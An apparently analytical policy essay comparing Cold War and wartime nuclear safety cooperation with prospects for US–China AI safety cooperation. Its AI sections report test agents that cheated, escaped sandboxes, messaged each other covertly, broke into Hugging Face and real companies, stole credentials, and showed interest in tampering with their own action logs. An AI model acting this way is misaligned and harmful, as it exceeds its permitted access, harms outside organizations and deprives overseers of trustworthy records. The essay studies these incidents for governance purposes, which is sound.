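Nuclear weapons can also have accidents, and a rival's poorly guarded weapon is dangerous to everyone. Most arrangements after Chernobyl left weapons out, and Article 3 of the notification convention made reporting weapons accidents voluntary. But the United States has sometimes helped other countries make their arsenals safer. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares four occasions when it decided whether to help.

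The best-known method is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by a higher authority. The United States developed these locks partly because it kept weapons at allied bases in Europe, where a few American guards might have been the only thing preventing an allied crew from using one. The earliest locks were fairly simple. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

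The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since a Soviet officer acting alone could also start a war. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech. A Soviet engineer who heard the idea could design a version without seeing an American warhead. In Ding's account, the United States shared the basic technique with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, the same years as the construction of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

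Later methods were harder to pass on because they were part of the warhead's design. A modern American warhead has a "strong link", which blocks the electrical path to the detonators until it receives a particular signal. It also has a "weak link", which is designed to fail early in a fire and disable the warhead before the strong link fails. To fit these parts, an engineer has to know how the weapon fires and how its materials behave when they burn or break. Anyone who helps a foreign laboratory with this work may learn its designs or reveal their own.

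Ding's explanation depends on tacit knowledge, the kind that people gain from practice and can't fully write down. Instructions may be enough for a simple lock, but for a complex system, specialists from both countries have to spend time together, look at equipment and discuss what went wrong in earlier attempts. The country giving help could reveal weaknesses in its own weapons, and the country receiving it could suspect that the foreign part contains a hidden switch to disable its arsenal. Ding argues that governments accept these risks when their technical communities already trust each other, and suggests that this matters for sharing AI safety methods too.

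Ding's example of a complex transfer that worked is Russia between 1994 and 2007. American and Russian weapons laboratories had begun visiting each other in the early 1990s, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanges about warhead safety and security. Specialists who had designed weapons for opposing sides got to know one another over years of meetings and joint projects.

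The United States did not share its complex methods with China in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories held some exchanges, mainly on keeping track of nuclear material, but these stopped at the end of the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Pakistan, which tested its first weapons in 1998, received American money, equipment and training to guard its arsenal, particularly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States withheld its more advanced locks, and Pakistani officers were also wary of letting Americans near their weapons.

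### What the four cases can show

Ding's cases show that a country can help even an intense rival with weapons safety, as the United States helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. They also fit the argument about trust, but there are only four of them, and another explanation fits them just as well.

| Case | Method | Trust between experts | Size of the other arsenal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
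| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Low | Thousands of warheads | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex | Low | A few hundred at most | Withheld |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Complex | Low | A few dozen at most | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | High | Thousands of warheads | Shared |

In both cases where Washington shared, the other country had an arsenal comparable to its own, so Washington may simply have helped where an accident or a stolen weapon would have mattered most. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a case in which the United States had a chance to give a simple lock to a small nuclear power it distrusted, or a complex lock to a large one, and none of the four cases fits that description.

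Trust in the Russian case is also hard to separate from politics. In 1994 Russia was short of money and no longer openly hostile, and it had material that Western governments feared would be stolen. Its laboratories had reason to welcome American visitors who brought funding. The trust may have made the work possible, or it may have grown because both governments had already decided on the work, and probably both are true. Ding's account of how knowledge passes between experts makes the first explanation plausible, since no one could have learned how to modify a warhead from funding alone.

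Helping Pakistan also raised a legal problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any country other than the five recognized nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue about whether a lock counts as such help, but an official who wanted to refuse could cite the treaty. This objection did not apply to China, which is one of the five.

The contrast between civil and military cooperation with China is stronger evidence for the line itself. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s. He describes China as "a latecomer in all and eager to learn".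 The American company Westinghouse later sold China a complete reactor design, the AP1000. According to Yanliang Pan, writing for the American diplomats' association, AP1000s now run at Haiyang, in Shandong province, and China is building its own version beside them.

The United States would let China build copies of an American power reactor but would not help it make a warhead safer. The kind of knowledge involved can explain this difference, but trust between the governments can't, because the same two governments were involved in both cases. Profit may also have played a part, since Westinghouse expected to make money from its reactor and nobody expected to make any from a safer Chinese warhead.

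### The seizure of Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on the night of 3 March 2022 and controlled it by morning. A training building caught fire during the fighting. Ukrainian staff continued to run the plant under Russian guard. The plant had no military nuclear role and Russia did not need its technology, but it had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity and stood on ground the Russian army wanted. Keeping civil reactors apart from weapons removed neither of these reasons for taking it.

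The safety arrangements took for granted that an operator answers to a regulator who can visit the plant. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, therefore had to spell out conditions that reactor engineers had rarely needed to think about. In March 2022 Grossi named seven "pillars" of safety and security in a war, which UN News' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026) lists. In short, they are:

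1. physically intact reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores;
2. safety and security systems that work at all times;
3. staff who can do their jobs and make decisions free of undue pressure;
4. a secure supply of power from the grid;
5. uninterrupted deliveries and transport;
6. radiation monitoring and emergency preparations;
7. reliable communication with the regulator and others.

In May 2023 Grossi gave the Security Council five principles specific to Zaporizhzhia. Under the first two, nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it, or use it to store heavy weapons or house soldiers who could carry out such attacks. The third and fourth protect the plant's outside power supply and the equipment its safety depends on. Under the fifth, nobody should do anything that undermines the other four.

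The pillars and principles are not a treaty and carry no penalties. Engineers were already working with armed soldiers in the building when Grossi announced the third pillar, so they could hardly be free of the undue pressure it prohibits. Still, the list lets the IAEA state which condition is not being met without ruling on who owns the plant or who fired a particular shell.

IAEA experts have lived at the Zaporizhzhia plant in rotation since September 2022. In early 2026 the IAEA had teams at all the plants affected by the war. The teams can look at equipment, talk to staff and report what they find, though Russian forces have sometimes kept them out of parts of the Zaporizhzhia plant. They can't give orders to plant staff or to either army.

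### The plant in December 2026

Russia still holds the plant, and its main weakness is its electricity supply. Staff shut down all six reactors at least four years ago, but the fuel in the reactors and storage pools still gives off heat, and the pumps that remove it need power. Ten power lines reached the site before the war, but by November 2026 only one still worked.

On 25 November that line failed too, reportedly because of military activity, and four diesel generators started automatically. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that staff later turned off two of them and, despite freezing weather, stopped heating the site to save fuel. On 1 December the plant received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).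 The plant then had enough diesel for a little over ten days. The outage lasted until the evening of 5 December.

This was the plant's 28th complete loss of outside power since the invasion. The 12th, on 13 December 2025, lasted more than two hours, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. The plant therefore lost outside power 16 times in less than a year, after 12 losses in nearly four years, and some of the recent outages have been much longer. The backup generators have always worked so far. The fuel also produces much less heat than it did in 2022, so if every generator stopped, the staff would have far more time to act than the operators at Fukushima had. But the generators are meant for short emergencies, and the plant now depends on them regularly.

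Repair crews could reach the damaged line because Russia and Ukraine stopped fighting in the area. The IAEA arranged the pause, the ninth to allow repairs at the plant. Its *Update 338* describes an earlier pause in January, when crews repaired a backup line. The two governments have agreed to these pauses even though they agree on almost nothing else about the plant, including who owns it.

An accident at Zaporizhzhia would contaminate territory that both countries claim, which is probably the main reason they keep agreeing to these pauses. More selfishly, Russia wants to keep a plant it hopes to run, and Ukraine wants to get it back undamaged. Neither motive has been enough to make the two sides leave the power lines alone.

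### Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Their main targets were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex of uranium facilities at Isfahan. These were the places where Iran's civil programme came closest to making bomb material. They did not attack Bushehr, Iran's one working nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. The attackers thus chose their targets using much the same line between reactors and weapons that the engineers had drawn.

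The consequences for safety were fairly small, and radiation outside the sites did not rise. Uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive and contains none of the iodine and caesium that fell on Europe in 1986. The main danger at an enrichment plant is chemical, because the uranium gas reacts with moisture in the air to form a highly corrosive acid. The acid can kill people nearby but does not drift across a continent.

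Since the attack, inspectors have been unable to verify any of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which they should check every month. By the IAEA's last count, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss a return to normal monitoring under the threat of more strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The only site inspectors had recently been able to visit was Bushehr, in September.

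The IAEA has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes its growing concern. A week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's fear that inspectors' information could help someone choose targets is self-serving, but it is not absurd for a country that has just been bombed.

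A second campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and this time weapons landed much closer to the reactor. On 17 March something destroyed a structure 350 metres from it, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. Iran reported another hit on the grounds a week later, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges ‘maximum restraint’ after Iran says strike hit Bushehr* (2026). On 4 April a fragment from a strike killed one of the plant's guards, but radiation did not rise and the reactor was undamaged. In July Grossi still said the IAEA had confirmed attacks near the plant but no direct attack on it, according to Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026).

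That distinction depends on treating the plant as little more than its reactor. The Fukushima reactors melted down because they lost outside power and backup generators, and this equipment is often well away from the reactor building. In April, Grossi also warned that auxiliary buildings may contain vital safety equipment.

On 20 July Iran accused the United States of striking Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant still under construction, and called on the IAEA to condemn the attack (Naharnet, *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site*, 2026). An unfinished plant has no used fuel, so bombing it can't release fallout.

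### A drone at Barakah

The war also reached a plant in a country that had not been fighting Iran. On 17 May 2026, a drone set fire to a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one of the plant's four reactors relied on emergency diesel power for about 24 hours. Emirati officials said the drones had come from Iraq, which would suggest that Iran-backed militias launched them, but nobody has independently confirmed who was responsible.

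In November 2022, Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid cut outside power to several nuclear plants whose reactors were running. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) overlooks this when it calls the strike on the UAE plant the first known case of an operating commercial reactor losing outside power because of a military attack.

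Two days after the attack on Barakah, Grossi warned the Security Council that a direct hit on the plant could cause a very high release of radioactivity (UN Web TV, *Rafael Mariano Grossi (IAEA) on the situation in the Middle East*). He said people up to several hundred kilometres away might have to shelter, leave or take iodine. On 26 May the Council condemned the strike. It had not managed to do the same over Zaporizhzhia, on which Russia has a veto.

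Engineers can reduce the danger only a little. When a reporter asked Grossi in June whether such attacks called for new design standards, he saw no need for a big overhaul but thought it might be worth looking again at how outside power lines reach a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight*. Extra lines and buried cables would help against a stray drone but would not stop an army that wanted to cut the power.

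### Did the split depend on nobody attacking reactors?

The exchange of safety knowledge in Vienna continued despite attacks on reactors. Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981. Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished plant at Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1988, while Moscow and Washington were learning to cooperate on safety. But none of these attacks hit a working power reactor, and neither superpower attacked the other's plants.

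The two superpowers had no special agreement to spare each other's reactors, and they hardly needed one, because a direct war between them would probably have become nuclear, and damaged power stations would have been a minor part of the disaster. Since they stayed at peace, the safety arrangements never had to protect either side's reactors from attack by the other.

The laws of war offer some protection, with gaps. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations if these could release enough radioactivity to cause severe civilian losses. It makes an exception if a station's electricity directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Enrichment plants do not get the same special protection. Russia and Ukraine are bound by the addition, but the United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it. Grossi regularly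 says that international humanitarian law protects nuclear power plants. That is true in general, since civilian buildings are protected in any war, but lawyers for an attacking country could argue that a particular attack was legal.

War can also make safety information more sensitive. A safety report identifies the equipment that a plant can't do without, which helps engineers find weak points but could also help a military officer choose targets. The emergency generators at Barakah and the power lines at Zaporizhzhia are publicly known. If governments expect attacks on reactors, they will have more reason to withhold such details, and reactor safety would become a little more like the guarding of nuclear material. So far there is little sign of this, and Ukraine still took a full part in the 2026 review under the safety convention.

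Cooperation on safety can therefore continue between countries at war, but it protects them much less. Protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant requires both armies to promise to leave it alone, and no safety treaty contains such a promise.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including enrichment and reprocessing plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even in years when their troops were fighting each other. Each government decides what to put on its own list, and neither can check whether the other's is complete.

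## Whether AI accidents create a comparable shared vulnerability

Chernobyl became other countries' problem because its fallout reached many of them, and they could detect it and trace it to its source. An AI accident, meaning unintended harm from an AI system, produces no fallout to measure. Software crosses borders more easily than fallout, but outsiders may not notice that something has gone wrong, and if they do, they may mistake it for an attack. Accidents at two American companies in 2026 are the first good evidence of how this works in practice.

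OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both test how well their models can hack. They run the models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, and try to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI let them install software from an internal store, and they found that they could leave each other messages there and exploit flaws in it to reach the internet. Some then guessed that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets, might have the answers.

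Between 11 and 13 July 2026 the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained nothing from this. Most already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous AI system but could not tell which model powered it. It treated the event as an attack and reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

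On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems, which the agents had also broken into. A day later its investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these passwords after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face as a cyberattack. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible.

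OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to discover agents doing much the same in a hacking test, but the staff advised that the test could continue. The agents overloaded the software store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board.

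### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations in six of them. The earliest of those runs dated from April. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the tests, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access when it did. Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise much of the time.

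One model stole passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It continued even after recognizing that the company was real. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used passwords stolen from the scanner to get further into that company. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

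Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. That reading is convenient for Anthropic and fits the first model poorly. Outsiders may also see little of such incidents. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its report had noticed nothing, and they might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet about its own accident.

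### An accident that looks like an attack

In 1986, Swedish researchers could tell from air samples that they were dealing with a reactor accident and not a bomb. Hugging Face had a much harder job, because a runaway agent and a hostile hacker steal passwords in the same way, and computer records don't show which one is responsible. To tell them apart, Hugging Face would have needed to know what people had asked the agents to do, but only OpenAI had the instructions and the agents' written reasoning.

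Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own, since it had the name of the server. But identifying OpenAI would not have shown that the break-in was an accident, because the same evidence could equally have pointed to a deliberate attack by someone at OpenAI or by a hacker who had broken into OpenAI first.

Both companies were American, and they worked out the connection within a day of OpenAI finding the passwords. Explaining the intrusion would have been much harder if the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's systems to look for answers. American officials would have had to persuade Beijing that a very skilful intrusion from an American company's servers was a test gone wrong. Their best evidence would have been OpenAI's own records, which the company could have altered and which would reveal much about an unreleased model. A government that had ordered a real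 attack could use the same excuse.

Outside reviewers can help somewhat. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study AI risks, investigate how its models had behaved. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, OpenAI and the reviewers published their reports in Chinese as well as English. But METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, so even the developer's account may be unreliable.

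### Four kinds of accident

The table applies the four-part test to accidents like those of 2026 and to three other kinds of harm. The entries are judgements, and the last two rows are largely guesswork because neither kind of harm has happened on a large scale.

| Accident | Does it cross borders? | Can outsiders detect it? | Can outsiders trace it? | Who is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into other systems | Easily | Sometimes | Often only with the developer's help | Anyone online |
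| A widely used model fails | Yes, wherever people use it | Usually | Usually | Mainly its users |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes, if the disease spreads | Yes, once people fall ill | Perhaps to a laboratory, rarely to a model | Everyone |
| A very capable system escapes control | Probably | Perhaps too late | Uncertain | Everyone, including its developer |

The failure of a widely used model would be the easiest to trace, because its customers would know whose product had stopped working. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues warn in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that such failures could spread through energy, transport, finance and communications. But rival countries might not both be harmed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, and China largely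 escaped because few organizations there used the product. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a failure of their models would probably do little harm there either. American companies are more exposed to flaws in Chinese models, because many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

A pathogen made with an AI model's help would threaten everyone. The person who made it might have meant harm, but for the developer it would be an accident, because safeguards should have stopped the model from helping. Tracing the outbreak to a model would be very hard. Governments argued for years about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Even if investigators traced an outbreak to a laboratory, they would still need records of what its staff had asked an AI. Someone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer might leave no records with anyone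 else.

Losing control of a very capable system is the danger that rivals would share most fully, because it would probably threaten the developer's own country first. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into OpenAI itself as well as Hugging Face. But OpenAI could shut them down once it noticed them, so the incident does not show how likely a worse loss of control is, and a government that doubts the danger has no reason to feel vulnerable to it.

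Fallout was easy to trace and endangered many countries at once. The AI accidents that threaten everyone are the hardest to trace, while the one that is easiest to trace mainly hurts a single company's customers.

### The European inquiries

The clearest official reaction from abroad came from the European Commission. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. Its AI Office had asked them for information after finding the documents they had released voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, could open formal investigations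 that month or in January, and had the power to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had affected any organizations in the EU. It had to ask the companies that caused the accidents, whereas in 1986 European governments could measure fallout from Chernobyl with their own instruments.

It may also lack the legal power to act. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies may still have broken the law by assessing the risks of that research badly, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers these accidents, it leaves a serious gap, since developers test their most capable models with some safeguards switched off. The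 Chernobyl accident also happened during a test, and the 1986 notification convention covers research reactors as well as power stations.

### A common danger or a chance to lead

Experts and officials in the United States and China have described AI risks as shared. Zeng and colleagues, most of them Chinese experts, write that "no nation can remain unaffected". They also complain that export controls and zero-sum thinking hinder cooperation, a criticism plainly aimed at Washington. On 17 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's announcement, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" (quoted in Chatham House, *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, 2026).

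In September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thought the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American side kept its controls on chip exports out of the talks. Similarly, reactor safety talks in 1986 did not wait for progress on missiles.

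Each side also has other reasons to talk and to distrust the other. Former American officials valued safety talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and weaknesses, a purpose somewhat like intelligence gathering, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Twelve days before Bessent described the proposal, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds that same month, but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

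Chinese reactions to the Hugging Face accident were mixed. After commercial models refused to process the hacking code, Hugging Face analysed the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. According to ChinaTalk, official channels on Chinese social media promoted the story that OpenAI had lost control and a Chinese model had come to the rescue, although Hugging Face seems to have used the model mainly to investigate afterwards. But the science ministry's newspaper treated the accident as a general problem for AI safety, and Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said the main lesson was not simply that Chinese models had beaten American ones.

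Some Chinese gloating does not rule out cooperation. In 1986 Reagan's advisers also looked for ways to profit from the Soviet Union's embarrassment, and the two governments still backed the same treaty. But a Soviet reactor accident brought American power companies few new customers and frightened voters about reactors everywhere, whereas an American AI accident can send business to China. Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reported fears of this within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A rival may well learn from the accident too, but it can take the customers without admitting that its own systems pose any danger.

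### Waiting for an "AI Chernobyl"

Some people think governments will agree on AI safety only after an "AI Chernobyl", a disaster too large to ignore. Nuclear history gives this view some support. The United States proposed a treaty after Three Mile Island without success, but governments adopted the 1986 conventions only five months after Chernobyl.

The 2026 accidents so far look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. They were alarming, but nobody has shown that they did serious damage abroad, and they have not produced a treaty. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the Hugging Face accident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent was still describing the alert channel with China as a plan in November. The accidents may not have prompted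 the talks, since Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May.

But a disaster could just as easily bring secrecy and blame. The Soviet Union hid the Maiak explosion for decades, and in 1986 it was honest mainly about what foreigners could check. After an AI disaster, foreigners might be able to check very little. The country responsible could deny the accident, and the victim could mistake it for an attack and retaliate before anyone explained it. Either government might then put AI research under military control, which would make the research more secret.

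For AI, this objection seems stronger than the hope that a disaster would bring agreement. Governments in 1986 may have responded more to fallout they could trace than to the size of the disaster, so even a large AI disaster might not prompt the same response if they could not trace its source. Waiting for a disaster would also waste time in which diplomats could prepare drafts like those that sped up the 1986 conventions. The reactor had stopped releasing large amounts of radioactive material by the time of the 1986 negotiations, so negotiators could work calmly. Governments could not count on that calm if an AI system were still out of control.

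## Whether AI safety knowledge can be separated from military and commercial advantage

An engineer can explain to a rival country how to build a containment building without helping it make a bomb. To cooperate on AI safety in the same way, governments would need knowledge that makes another country's AI systems safer without making them much more powerful. Some knowledge of this kind exists, but many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful, and people can learn about dangerous abilities from the tests for them.

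The nearest AI equivalent of a containment building is probably the sandbox in which a developer tests an agent. Advice on building a better sandbox does not improve the agent. But unlike reactors, AI models learn from published text, so a public description of a sandbox might end up in the training data of the models it is meant to contain.

### Four risks of helping a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on AI safety:

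- The work could advance the most capable AI in general, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help the weaker side catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers would need to know how those networks work.
- One side could abuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

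Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could most easily cooperate on tools for verifying claims and on written standards. They thought it would be harder to share computing infrastructure or run joint evaluations. They compared only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so the easiest areas for cooperation are not necessarily the most worthwhile.

The table applies similar questions to six kinds of knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess interpretability or alignment training as separate areas, so those two rows are more of a guess.

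| Knowledge | How it could make a rival safer | What else the rival could gain | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Find dangerous behaviour before release | Ways to get more out of a model | Yes for everyday faults, hardly for weapons or hacking |
| Incident data | Avoid repeating an accident | Details of unreleased models and security holes | The lessons, but not the full records |
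| Verification tools | Show that the other side keeps its promises | A look inside data centres | Yes, if limited to agreed facts |
| Interpretability | Find hidden faults in a model | Ways to remove safeguards or improve the model | The methods more than the findings |
| Alignment training | Make models do what people intend | A better product | Only with a real loss |
| Security of model weights | Prevent theft by criminals or third countries | Better protection against the other side's spies | General standards only |

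### Tests, incidents and verification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Rivals could share tests for false or biased answers with little risk. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because evaluators need to find out the most a model can do, and anyone else can use the same techniques to get more out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products. Someone who wanted a model that could help design a pathogen could also use a reliable test of that ability to measure their progress.

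Commercial rivals have shared some evaluations. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety and misalignment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Anthropic therefore published a result that favoured a competitor. But both companies were American, and they tested only models already public.

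Incident data can also be fairly easy to share, depending on how much detail it contains. OpenAI failed to pass on warnings between teams before the break-in at Hugging Face, and any developer could learn from that failure without learning how OpenAI builds its models. The full records are more sensitive because they show how an unreleased model breaks into computers. If a software flaw lets an agent escape its sandbox, hackers may also be able to use it to break in until someone fixes it.

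Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it. Existing databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

Unlike evaluation, verification checks a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to discover what data a model learned from, whereas a verifier would confirm that the developer had used a particular data set. Rivals can therefore agree in advance on what they will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A similar tool for AI might confirm how much computing power a developer had used to train a model.

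An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its owners guard it, and a country that helped design the tool could hide a flaw in it to help itself cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find the flaws. Many of the methods were at an early stage in 2025.

Verification is promising, but it resembles nuclear safeguards more than reactor safety. It would help a government trust a rival's promise about its AI systems, but confirming how much computing power went into a model would not by itself make the model safer.

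### Looking inside a model, training it and guarding it

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, hoping to detect problems such as deception of users or a planted backdoor. But a method that locates what makes a model refuse dangerous requests also shows anyone with a copy of the model what to remove. The method may also help developers correct ordinary weaknesses. Researchers could share their methods without sharing any company's model, but a rival might then learn less about the systems that worry it most.

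Alignment training is the clearest case of overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a safety technique that also improves performance. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its standard GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times larger. A company that gave away such a method before its competitors had it would have made their models safer and also much easier to sell.

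A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Rival governments have some reason to help each other guard weights, because a terrorist group that stole them could threaten both. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that leave each developer's own defences secret, much as countries have agreed on standards for cryptographic equipment. This is a little like the American decision to describe a simple lock for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. But a government that hopes to steal its rival's weights has good reason not to help protect them, and better security doesn't help with open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

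### One model for many customers

A power reactor and a warhead are different machines, but a hospital, a bank and an army can all use the same general-purpose AI model. An army would hesitate to rely on a model that ignored instructions or invented facts, so an alignment method that corrected these faults would make the army more willing to use the model in war.

A power station in Ukraine did not compete for customers with one in Pennsylvania. But AI companies often compete for the same customers around the world, so a company that shares a safety method can lose sales if the method improves a competitor's product.

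Better safety methods could also encourage developers to move faster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues of a technology race in which spending on safety could increase the overall risk because it encouraged competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Nobody has shown that shared safety research has had this effect in practice, but the model is a reason to doubt that helping a rival with safety always makes everyone safer.

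The overlap matters less for knowledge that is already public. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and was still ahead in the latest complete figures. Most of the research, however, came from Americans working without foreign co-authors. University researchers therefore have something like the habit of exchange that reactor scientists developed before Chernobyl. How long they keep it may depend on what governments treat as secret.

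### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. AI developers test whether their models can find weaknesses in it, partly to learn what the models can do before release. In July 2026, Anthropic openly published two such findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

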